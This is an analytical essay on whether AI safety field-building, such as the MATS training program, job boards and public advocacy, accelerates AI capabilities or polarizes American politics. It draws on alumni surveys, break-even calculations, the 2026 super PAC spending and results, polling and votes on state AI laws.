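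The clearest case is Situational Awareness, an investment fund that shares its name with an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team. The essay argued that superintelligence was close and that America should extend its lead. According to *What just happened?*, the fund recently invested $400 million to relieve a key bottleneck in chip production. Its research director, Carl Shulman, used to work at MIRI. The investment directly links the safety community to faster chip production, though one commenter objected that Aschenbrenner openly wants America to race, so nobody misused his message. The case also involves someone from the movement becoming an investor, rather than a warning persuading an outsider to invest.

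Critics often assert the advertising effect without measuring it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Some coverage, such as Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, raised the possibility that the statement was hype. People who sell AI have a reason to describe it as immensely powerful, but that motive isn't evidence that anyone invested because of the statement.

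Stock prices offer a more objective test, although the results so far are weak. *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) studied the daily share prices of 15 large American companies involved in AI from March 2004 to March 2024. After shocks that hit every sector at once were removed, there were still days when the AI companies' shares moved unusually sharply together. Those days seemed to cluster around acquisitions and new products. None of the 20 largest shocks to the AI companies fell in 2023, the year of both the extinction statement and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

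That counts slightly against the idea that warnings excite investors. But ChatGPT's launch isn't among the 20 largest shocks either, so the method can miss very important events. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for the AI boom, hardly registers in the AI-specific part of the analysis. Campos-Martins also found it hard to match the dates to news reports. And share prices don't cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private throughout the period.

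Frightening texts about AI can move markets. In February 2026, a widely read report predicted severe economic disruption from AI. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) reported that shares in companies named in the report, such as DoorDash, Uber and Mastercard, fell by 4% or more. The wider market rebounded the next day, according to The Spokesman-Review, and a Deutsche Bank strategist said the report's "vibes-to-substance ratio" was undeniably high. Investors sold shares in businesses that AI seemed to threaten, but neither article shows that they put the money into AI companies. The report also concerned the economy rather than human extinction.

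Economists have also studied how markets reacted to ChatGPT and later model releases, but a release changes what people can buy as well as what they believe. The effects of warnings are hard to separate from the effects of products because the two tend to come out together. The pause letter was published about a week after GPT-4, so a rise in AI funding that spring could have been a response to either. A better test would be to ask investors, soon after they first invested in an AI company, what had convinced them that the technology would be so powerful.

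## Whether training programs send people into capabilities work

Field-building could also speed up AI development through the people it trains. Safety researchers need to know how to train language models and run experiments on them, and AI companies hire for the same skills. A program that teaches these skills may therefore supply the companies with staff. Most of the evidence comes from MATS, which publishes more about its alumni than most similar programs.

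MATS pairs researchers with mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and most of the researchers then stay on for a funded extension. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month of computing power. Many of the mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and MATS says all three companies have hired some of its more than 527 alumni.

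### Where the alumni went

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned), another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

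MATS originally reported 7%, then corrected it to 1.4% because two of the five people it had counted fell outside the survey's scope and two others had answered late. Including the late answers would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because several other alumni also answered late. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third described work on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which doesn't sound like capabilities work.

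These numbers are too small to conclude much from, and more than half of the alumni didn't answer. If a tenth of the roughly 85 who didn't answer worked on capabilities, that would be eight or nine people, compared with the one in the published figure. In an analysis of a later survey, MATS warns that its respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

In 2026, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* said that MATS's long-term career data showed eight people in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. The commenter wrote of "our alumni", so presumably works at MATS. The 2024 survey had shown a more favorable ratio of 35 to one, not counting independent researchers. The commenter didn't define either kind of role, but eight to one is probably the better guide, since it seems to come from tracking careers over time.

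The newest data don't include the share of alumni working on capabilities. In December 2025, MATS (2025) reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. A year later, MATS reported 75% for alumni who graduated before 2026. The drop could come from adding a year of recent graduates, some of whom may still be looking for work, rather than from people leaving the field.

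If the eight-to-one ratio also holds for this group, about 9% of alumni work on capabilities. MATS had about 446 alumni in January 2026, so 9% would be roughly 40 people. In the worst case, all of the remaining quarter work on capabilities, and the ratio is three to one.

### How much harm would cancel the good

With eight safety recruits for every capabilities recruit, the program does net harm only if the average capabilities recruit does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety recruit does good. In 2023, MATS judged that adding one of its typical scholars to safety work would offset adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers. It argued that safety had more easy problems left to solve and that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". By that estimate, eight safety recruits would offset 40 to 80 capabilities recruits.

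The commenter from 2026 went further, suggesting that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they said ten "isn't crazy". At 100 to one, eight safety recruits would offset 800 capabilities recruits. Neither estimate comes with a derivation, and both seem to come from people with a stake in the program.

Another commenter in the same discussion illustrated the reasoning with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the graduates went into capabilities work.

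This ratio is a sensible measure if dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work. In the example, dangerous AI arrives about 5% sooner, but safety researchers work 50% faster, so they finish 43% more research before then. By the same reasoning, one additional safety researcher offsets ten additional capabilities researchers, because there are ten times as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers. A program could therefore send ten out of every eleven graduates into capabilities work without reducing the amount of safety research finished before dangerous AI arrives.

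That conclusion assumes that all researchers are equally productive, but a person on Anthropic's pretraining team is not a typical capabilities researcher. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 capabilities researchers do work that brings dangerous AI closer, adding one more of them cancels out one safety researcher rather than a tenth of one. With eight safety recruits for every capabilities recruit, the program would still come out well ahead. The result would reverse only if its capabilities recruits were, on average, more than eight times as important as an ordinary researcher at the frontier. That is unlikely for a typical recruit, but a single recruit as influential as Alec Radford, who helped start the GPT project, could outweigh many ordinary ones.

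The estimate of the good is just as uncertain. One participant in the discussion thought most current alignment work was useless, as most work in any field is, and that people in AI safety do good mainly by helping others understand the situation. Another expected AI systems to permanently overtake perhaps half of the people who enter safety research in the next year. If either is right, the average safety recruit contributes less research than the break-even calculation assumes. But AI could overtake new capabilities researchers just as easily, which would reduce the harm they do too.

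### Safety jobs that advance capabilities

Work on a safety team can also make AI more powerful. This is a more serious problem, and one of Ngo's main complaints. In the 2024 survey, alumni chose their own category, and those on safety teams at AI companies generally chose alignment or control. Dario Amodei's safety researchers could have done the same in 2019, when they were helping to scale up GPT-2.

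Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that "all safety work is capabilities work." His example was RLHF, which showed companies how useful a steerable model could be. He could imagine avoiding such effects only in a secret laboratory with enormous resources and completely loyal staff. He thought commercial pressure would lead someone to build advanced AI anyway, so it was better to make safe systems that could compete.

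The eight-to-one ratio can absorb a fair amount of this. Take nine graduates, eight in safety jobs and one in capabilities, and suppose that a share *s* of the safety jobs in effect only advance capabilities. If one person's safety work does as much good as one person's capabilities work does harm, the program breaks even when

8(1 − *s*) = 1 + 8*s*

which gives *s* = 7/16, or about 44%. So if just under half of the "safety" jobs are really capabilities jobs, the program achieves nothing on balance, and above that it does harm.

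The result changes a lot with the weights. If one safety recruit offsets *w* capabilities recruits, the break-even share is (8*w* − 1) / (8*w* + 8):

| Capabilities recruits offset by one safety recruit | Break-even share of "safety" jobs that really advance capabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

With MATS's weights, the program would do net harm only if nearly all the safety jobs were mislabelled. If a capabilities recruit instead does twice as much harm as a safety recruit does good, the program would do net harm if just a quarter of those jobs were mislabelled.

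The formula is harsh in treating a job that advances capabilities as having no safety value, since many jobs probably do some of both. If all eight safety recruits do their full amount of good but also advance capabilities, the program breaks even with equal weights when each advances them seven-eighths as much as a full-time capabilities researcher does. Few safety jobs are likely to come near that level.

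The share of alumni at AI companies would at least give an upper limit on the share doing capabilities work. When a reader asked for it in 2024, MATS replied that it was researching where each graduate had gone and would publish the results separately. The headline shares on its website still don't separate AI companies from other employers. MATS gave separate figures for frontier companies in its analysis of the later survey, but the categories overlap too much to give a useful limit. In most cohorts, at least two-thirds of respondents counted as working at a frontier company, while nearly all counted as working at an AI safety organisation. Three of the 13 alumni who endorse the program on a 2026 copy of its home page work at Anthropic, at least two of them on safety, but MATS presumably chose them as good examples.

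One commenter on Bergal's post raised a more basic objection, which also applies to jobs outside the companies. Some research makes today's models reliable enough to deploy, but its methods may stop working once AI systems are much more capable than people. The research would then help companies sell AI and move faster without solving the problem the safety field exists to solve. The commenter no longer believed the extreme version of this argument, but thought that MATS focused mostly on such near-term research, and allowed that this might not be a mistake. Anyone who accepts the argument would also have to count some independent researchers and nonprofit staff in *s*.

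Safety researchers don't always need to join a frontier company. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd said researchers can do excellent work on how models work internally using freely available models that are somewhat behind the best. He thought other research, such as testing whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, needed better models. A program that wanted to lower *s* could therefore steer people towards the first kind of work and employers outside the frontier companies, without much harm to their research.

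### What trainees would have done otherwise

The career data show where people went after the program, but not where they would have gone without it. In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS argued that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway. The typical scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. These backgrounds are a good reason to think MATS adds few people to AI as a whole, but they also make it harder to give the program full credit for each graduate's safety career.

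Suppose 90 people finish a program, and 80 go into safety and 10 into capabilities. Without the program, 60 might have gone into safety, 20 into capabilities and 10 into something else. The program would then have added 20 people to safety and kept 10 out of capabilities. But it would report the same eight-to-one ratio if 75 would have gone into safety anyway, 5 into capabilities and 10 into something else. In that case it would have added five people to each field, for no net benefit if each extra person in capabilities does as much harm as each extra person in safety does good.

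Some evidence supports each story. MATS reported what its scholars might otherwise have done in the winter of 2023–24. Scholars could give more than one answer, and 24% might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, while 21% might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. These were plans for one winter, so they are weak evidence about whole careers. MATS also found that 30% of the alumni in its 2024 survey would have taken part without any stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field without MATS. One respondent would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

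MATS also tried to deter people who mainly wanted a career in AI. In 2023, MATS said it deliberately paid much less than an industry internship, asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, and advertised mostly within the safety and effective altruism communities. Some of these barriers may be lower now. The stipend has risen from $4,800 a month in 2023 to $6,400, and MATS has sponsored the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, which addressed its notice about the program to "AI builders". Wider advertising should bring in more people who would otherwise never have worked on safety, but also more who would be happy to work on either safety or capabilities.

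A better test would compare the careers of applicants MATS narrowly accepted with those of applicants it narrowly rejected. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS, found that none had published such a comparison. MATS could do this without turning away anyone it wanted, and could find many of the outcomes in public career profiles. The comparison would reveal less about the very best applicants, who may account for much of the good and the harm. It would still show whether the program moves ordinary applicants into or out of capabilities work, which no survey of graduates can show.

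Choosing fellows partly by lottery would be more demanding than checking what happened to past applicants, and someone at MATS objected to it. Mentors are unpaid and insist on picking the people they work with, and MATS thinks too little time remains before advanced AI to give places to weaker candidates. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to following up on past applicants.

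### Job boards

A job board reaches many more people than a training program, and its operators have less influence over what readers do once hired. 80,000 Hours runs the best-known board in the field, and critics have attacked it for listing jobs at AI companies.

Raemon argued in the July 2024 forum post *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve free help with recruiting. Raemon also opposed listing jobs at Anthropic, but thought that case less clear. The head of the job board agreed with much of the criticism of OpenAI and had lost confidence that the company would prioritise preventing a catastrophe. But he said a listing was not an endorsement, and that 80,000 Hours had already restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

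*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complained more broadly that the 80,000 Hours job board had listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety even when they looked more like lobbying or engineering support, and that it did not warn applicants about the companies' records. 80,000 Hours replied that working at a leading AI company, even in a role unrelated to safety, could be the best career step for some readers.

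That advice might be right for someone who gains experience and then moves to safety, but it makes some capabilities work an intended result of field-building. Leverage estimates should count these jobs as capabilities work until the person moves. Bergal's surveys can't show how many people followed the advice and never moved to safety.

Keeping people away from AI companies also has a downside. One participant in the dispute thought a job at OpenAI was much more likely to advance capabilities than independent research, but partly because independent researchers are less likely to achieve anything. Recruits who do no harm because they get little done don't help safety much.

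### Safety-aware staff and Mechanize

Some capabilities recruits may do good because they understand the danger. A commenter on Bergal's post suggested they would be more likely than other staff to change their minds in response to new evidence and move to safety work. They might also use what they had learned about safety to build stronger models, but the commenter guessed the effect was positive overall. Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic and the many employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* make this plausible, since staff who had never heard the arguments would be less likely to resign publicly or sign. If one in ten recruits eventually did enough good to each cancel the harm of two others, the total harm would fall by about a third.

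But knowing the arguments doesn't always make people cautious. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. He had co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and that many people working on safety rely on. Mechanize's two other founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had also worked at Epoch. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that social media users attacked the plan and questioned Epoch's integrity.

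Mechanize does capabilities work by building simulated workplaces, such as a software engineer's desk, in which AI systems learn to do jobs through reinforcement learning. According to *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, Besiroglu wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", and the company's backers include Google's Jeff Dean. How much Mechanize speeds up AI depends on whether other companies would have built equally good training environments, and nobody seems to have estimated that.

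Epoch is not a training program. Its founders seem to have sincerely concluded that faster automation would be good, and were not recruits drawn into capabilities work by high pay. A change of mind like theirs is harder to prevent, because screening applicants for motivation would not catch people whose views change years later. A forum commenter asked whether Epoch had taken donations on the understanding that it shared its donors' worries and, if so, whether it might owe them a chance to redirect unspent money. The commenter did not claim that Epoch had done anything wrong.

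A few founders can also matter a lot for AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, almost certainly would not exist without MATS. In December 2025, MATS counted 10% of its pre-2025 alumni as co-founders of active AI safety start-ups. But a career survey in 2024 could have counted all three future founders of Mechanize as working on safety. A program that wants to know its net effect therefore has to follow its alumni for years, including those who stop answering its surveys.

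## Whether public campaigning has polarized AI politics

Advocacy can also do harm by turning AI safety into a party issue. Polarization means that opinion on an issue divides by political party, so that gaining support from one side loses support from the other. This would make legislation harder to pass in the United States, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and neither party usually has that many. A campaign that won over every Democrat and lost every Republican might gain supporters overall, but its bill would still fail.

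### The case against a popular movement

In September 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that efforts to build a popular movement would quite likely do more harm than good. At the time, Yudkowsky and Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a PauseAI campaign against Google DeepMind had made national headlines in Britain.

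A large movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, and nobody yet knows which AI rules will be useful for that long. Leicht thinks a movement's demand to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing, would have been unworkable by 2025. A small group of experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but members of a movement often see a change of aim as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see how many people were dying, but AI safety has no comparable death count. If the movement's demand is just "regulate AI", a politician can satisfy it with a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

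Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement, because few people will march about loss of control alone. Organisers therefore have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general. Those causes are easier to campaign on and may end up setting the movement's direction. Transformer reported a small example of this in March, when protesters rallied against the AI race outside Anthropic's office. AI-generated coverage of the event showed a woman shouting in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner.

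Leicht also worries about credibility. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He credits opposition on the populist right, which Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn championed and which politicians believed was genuine. A politician who hears from 5,000 angry voters takes them as a sign of what many others think, which matters more than the 5,000 votes themselves. If a funder has organised the 5,000, they are a much weaker sign, and opponents who find out can dismiss everyone else who complains.

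Policy experts could suffer too, because opponents would blame them for the movement's worst behaviour. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only when people can tell the two apart. Leicht thinks people are unlikely to do so here, because the same funders would often pay for both.

These are mostly predictions. Leicht gives no example of a vote that safety campaigners have already lost this way. He supports some forms of advocacy. He praises expert lobbying and recommends narrowly focused groups such as Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

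Some people who do want a movement share his fear of polarization. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a forum post by a long-time campaigner on inequality and emissions, warns that a left-right split would be a serious problem and is "almost inevitably" happening. The post suggests ways to interest conservatives, but the campaigner does not want to pretend to be one.

### The case that political will is the bottleneck

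*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a forum post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues for much more advocacy. It claims that good safety measures already exist but that governments don't require them, because most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. About a third mentioned cyber risks, and fewer than 1% described a threat to humanity's existence.

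The post's best-known figure, about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, comes from a 2025 count by Jason Green-Lowe, who found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that wanted the government to license the most powerful AI systems. CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, approached both parties to avoid making the issue partisan, and closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. CAIP made mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, but its supporters also blame funders who are more comfortable with research.

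The ratio shows that advocacy is scarce, but not that more of it would help. If each new advocate made AI politics a little more partisan, a shortage of advocates would be a good thing. The CeSIA post answers this objection in a single line, saying that AI policy is already partisan. Even if that were true, it could become much more partisan.

In one case, a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of Canadian members of parliament who publicly signed its statement on superintelligence, and hearings followed. So advocacy can win cross-party support, at least in Canada and when it starts with private meetings.

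The two sides disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. The CeSIA post is mainly about meetings with officials, which Leicht wants to protect, and it sets aside the question of public pressure. Leicht mainly disagrees with people who want to use public anger. One commenter on the CeSIA post thought that a public that simply believes "AI bad" is close to ideal for safety advocates, because they have a villain and only need to connect the anger to a policy. When asked about racist AI systems, for instance, advocates could agree that these are a problem and add that the companies don't know how to control what their systems do.

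The commenter calls this bridge-building, and Leicht would probably call it the first stage of capture. It seems a good way to win a large audience. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes groups that worry about AI but have little else in common, including striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of planned data centres, and researchers who write reports on the singularity. Getting the writers and neighbours to oppose AI companies is much easier than getting them to care about independent tests for deception.

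### Sacks's charges

The best-known political attack on the movement came from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means scaring the government into rules that suit a large company and burden its smaller rivals.

A few weeks later, Sacks widened the charge, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has traced more than $1 billion from a few donors to efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI and concludes that these efforts form a top-down network rather than a grassroots movement.

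The history of the field's funding shows that Weiss-Blatt is largely right about the small number of donors. But her total includes research as well as advocacy, so it greatly overstates spending on persuading the public.

Sacks also cited a finding that 83% of people in China think AI does more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives the same figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. Americans' views therefore seem similar to those in other rich Western countries, which a campaign aimed at Americans would not easily explain.

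Persuasion is also harder than the charge implies. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a study of doorstep conversations, which found that ten minutes of one of the best methods known shifts attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. If opinion follows a bell curve and is evenly split, that moves about 3% of people from one side to the other.

The public mostly worries about different things than the movement does. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told Fortune that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. Poll results are broadly consistent with this. In 2024, 66% of Americans told Pew they were highly concerned about misinformation from AI, and 56% about job losses. In 2025, YouGov found 43% concerned that AI might cause human extinction. The two pollsters asked different questions, so their figures are only roughly comparable,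 but a successful campaign about extinction should have made it rank higher among these concerns.

The charge is therefore weak as an account of public opinion, but it is better evidence of how officials respond to the movement. Leicht had written two months earlier that senior officials were watching where safety groups got their money and dismissing advice they could link to the main funders, and Sacks then did this in public.

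But Sacks was a technology investor who already opposed regulation, and he might have found another reason to dismiss safety advocates. He also targeted donors, policy groups and a company, the elite side of the field that Leicht wants to shield from protesters. Avoiding a popular movement didn't protect them, and a movement with many small donors and members would have been harder to describe as a billionaires' plot.

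### The super PACs

A super PAC is an American campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The AI industry's main super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

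The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that it was set up to counter Leading the Future and started months later. The order matters because the industry had its money ready before the safety side had an election network, and at a time when Leicht still thought the push for a popular movement was at a very early stage.

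AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. Almost a third of it went to one Democratic primary in New York, where the target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Sataua's figures for some of the main contests are as follows:

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores from Leading the Future, about $15 million for him from Public First | Bores lost |
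| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future, $0.9 million for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | $0.6 million for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Flint lost |
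| Nebraska, Senate | $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Ricketts won |

Neither side can claim much from the Bores race. Public First spent almost twice as much as its opponent and lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). So voters didn't reject the issue, and either candidate would have entered office having promised to work on it. The race is also weak evidence against Leicht's view that safety arguments can't become a political platform, though a Manhattan primary is an unusually favourable setting for them.

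The commenter who welcomed public anger wrote that Bores lost by only four points when people had expected ten or fifteen, and thought the industry's open attacks had helped him. The attacks may have helped, but the $15 million spent on his side may have helped more.

After the primary, both networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

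The combined results for AI and cryptocurrency were worse. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side those industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. High win rates mean little for such groups, because they also fund candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that the main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

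The industry and safety networks both spent on both parties, each through one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. In Florida, the industry supported the Democrat and the safety side supported the Republican. Both sets of donors evidently wanted allies in both parties. The attacks were more lopsided. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.

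If the safety side keeps spending against Republicans, the party will have good reason to see AI sceptics as opponents. This is probably the clearest way the safety side's spending could polarize the issue. But the biggest target was Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whose record on AI is mostly about data centres, so the spending was not only about safety.

Data centres mattered much more to voters than super PACs did. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won a normally safe Republican seat. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. This backlash hurt the AI industry without the safety movement having to organise it. It fits Leicht's expectation that other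 grievances would be easier to campaign on than catastrophic risk.

### What voters of each party think

In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, including 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters. Republicans were, if anything, more worried at the start of the public debate. The difference had gone by 2025, when Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew's earlier surveys had found more concern among Republicans.

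Support for AI rules is high in both parties. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post on public messaging, cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) reports strong support from both parties for a federal AI agency and for government-designed tests.

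Republicans have not turned against AI rules in large majorities, which they should have done if the campaigns of 2023 to 2026 had polarized voters. At most, they have gone from being more worried than Democrats to being about equally worried. A reaction against advocates could have caused that shift, but so could the change of president in January 2025, since people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well.

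This agreement might not survive a loud national argument, because people with weak opinions often adopt their party's position once leaders start fighting over an issue. Most people who support AI rules in a poll don't think about them much. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* notes that only about 1% of Americans have named AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. Public concern about AI is already rising. A CNN poll in September 2026 found that more than three-quarters of Americans had fears about the growth of AI.

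### Votes and laws

The Senate's July 2025 vote on a proposed ban on state AI laws is the best evidence that AI regulation can win support from both parties. Republicans controlled the Senate and the AI industry wanted the ban, but only one senator voted to keep it. Congress also left a similar measure out of that year's defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which made opposition to those laws the official position of a Republican White House.

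The states that have passed the strongest safety laws are all Democratic:

- California's SB-53 became law in September 2025.
- Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
- Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028.

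Democratic states pass more regulation of most industries, so this pattern is weak evidence that AI in particular has become partisan. Votes within a state are more informative. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1, so nearly all of its Republicans either supported the bill or missed the vote. The industry's attack on Bores came after that vote, in his own party's primary.

Views on AI in Congress are also mixed. In September 2026, Newsweek scored every member from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties were closer on national security, where Republicans averaged 4.4 and Democrats 3.9, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Rouhandeh describes the overall results as largely mixed across party lines.

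Members of Congress who talk about the most extreme risks also come from both parties. The CeSIA post counts 39 members who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. Republicans held slightly more than half the seats, so about 20 of the 39 would be Republicans if party made no difference. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) gives a much higher count of 42 senators and 120 House members who have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Amram had an AI model grade everyone first and then checked the senators more carefully than the House members, so the House number is less reliable.

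The parties diverge when members have to back a bill publicly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, describes three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Democrats lead two of them, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The third, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican backer. An earlier bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have required tests for loss of control before a model's release.

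One explanation is that some Republicans who are worried about AI are unwilling to oppose the president. In September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described Trump as completely committed to AI and agreement on federal regulation that year as almost unimaginable. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by then. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only one with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak measure on household electricity costs. But inaction is not always a sign of polarization, since Congress often fails to pass bills on subjects that nobody has campaigned about.

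The claim that AI policy is "already partisan" therefore holds for the White House, data centres and the sponsors of the newest bills, but not for public opinion or the votes on state laws.

### Three causes that look alike

A Republican might oppose an AI safety bill in reaction to the people who campaigned for it, in response to companies that would have lobbied against any regulation, or to follow the party's leader. A leverage estimate should subtract only the opposition that the movement caused, including through any lobbying it provoked.

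Some evidence suggests that advocates provoked a reaction. Sacks attacked them by name, and Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against a legislator because of a safety law. But these were responses to donors, a company and a successful bill, more than to protests or books. If advocates provoked the industry, they probably did so mainly through quiet lobbying in state capitals, a method that most critics of a popular movement approve of. Advocates who want binding rules can hardly avoid such opposition, so it may be better to treat it as a consequence of seeking a law than as a campaigning mistake.

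Much of the industry's spending would probably have come anyway. Crypto companies spent about $170 million on the 2026 elections, although no movement was warning that cryptocurrency could cause human extinction, and the AI networks copied their methods. In Brussels, companies already dominated access to officials in 2023. The CeSIA post cites a count of 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission officials and outside groups, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society. Any industry this rich will fight regulation that threatens its profits, and AI companies also face proposed rules on copyright, jobs and electricity. The movement may still have started the fight earlier, and it helped determine who the first target was.

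General party conflict best explains the split over data centres. The Trump administration has tied its economic programme to AI, which makes it politically risky for Republicans in Congress to object to data centres and gives Democrats a reason to. The split over data centres is also the widest gap in Newsweek's scores, although data centres were never the safety movement's main cause. If safety campaigns were the main source of polarization, the widest gap would probably be on safety.

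On this evidence, advocates have probably caused only a small part of the partisan division so far. But all three causes operated during the same two years, so nobody can separate their effects from timing alone.

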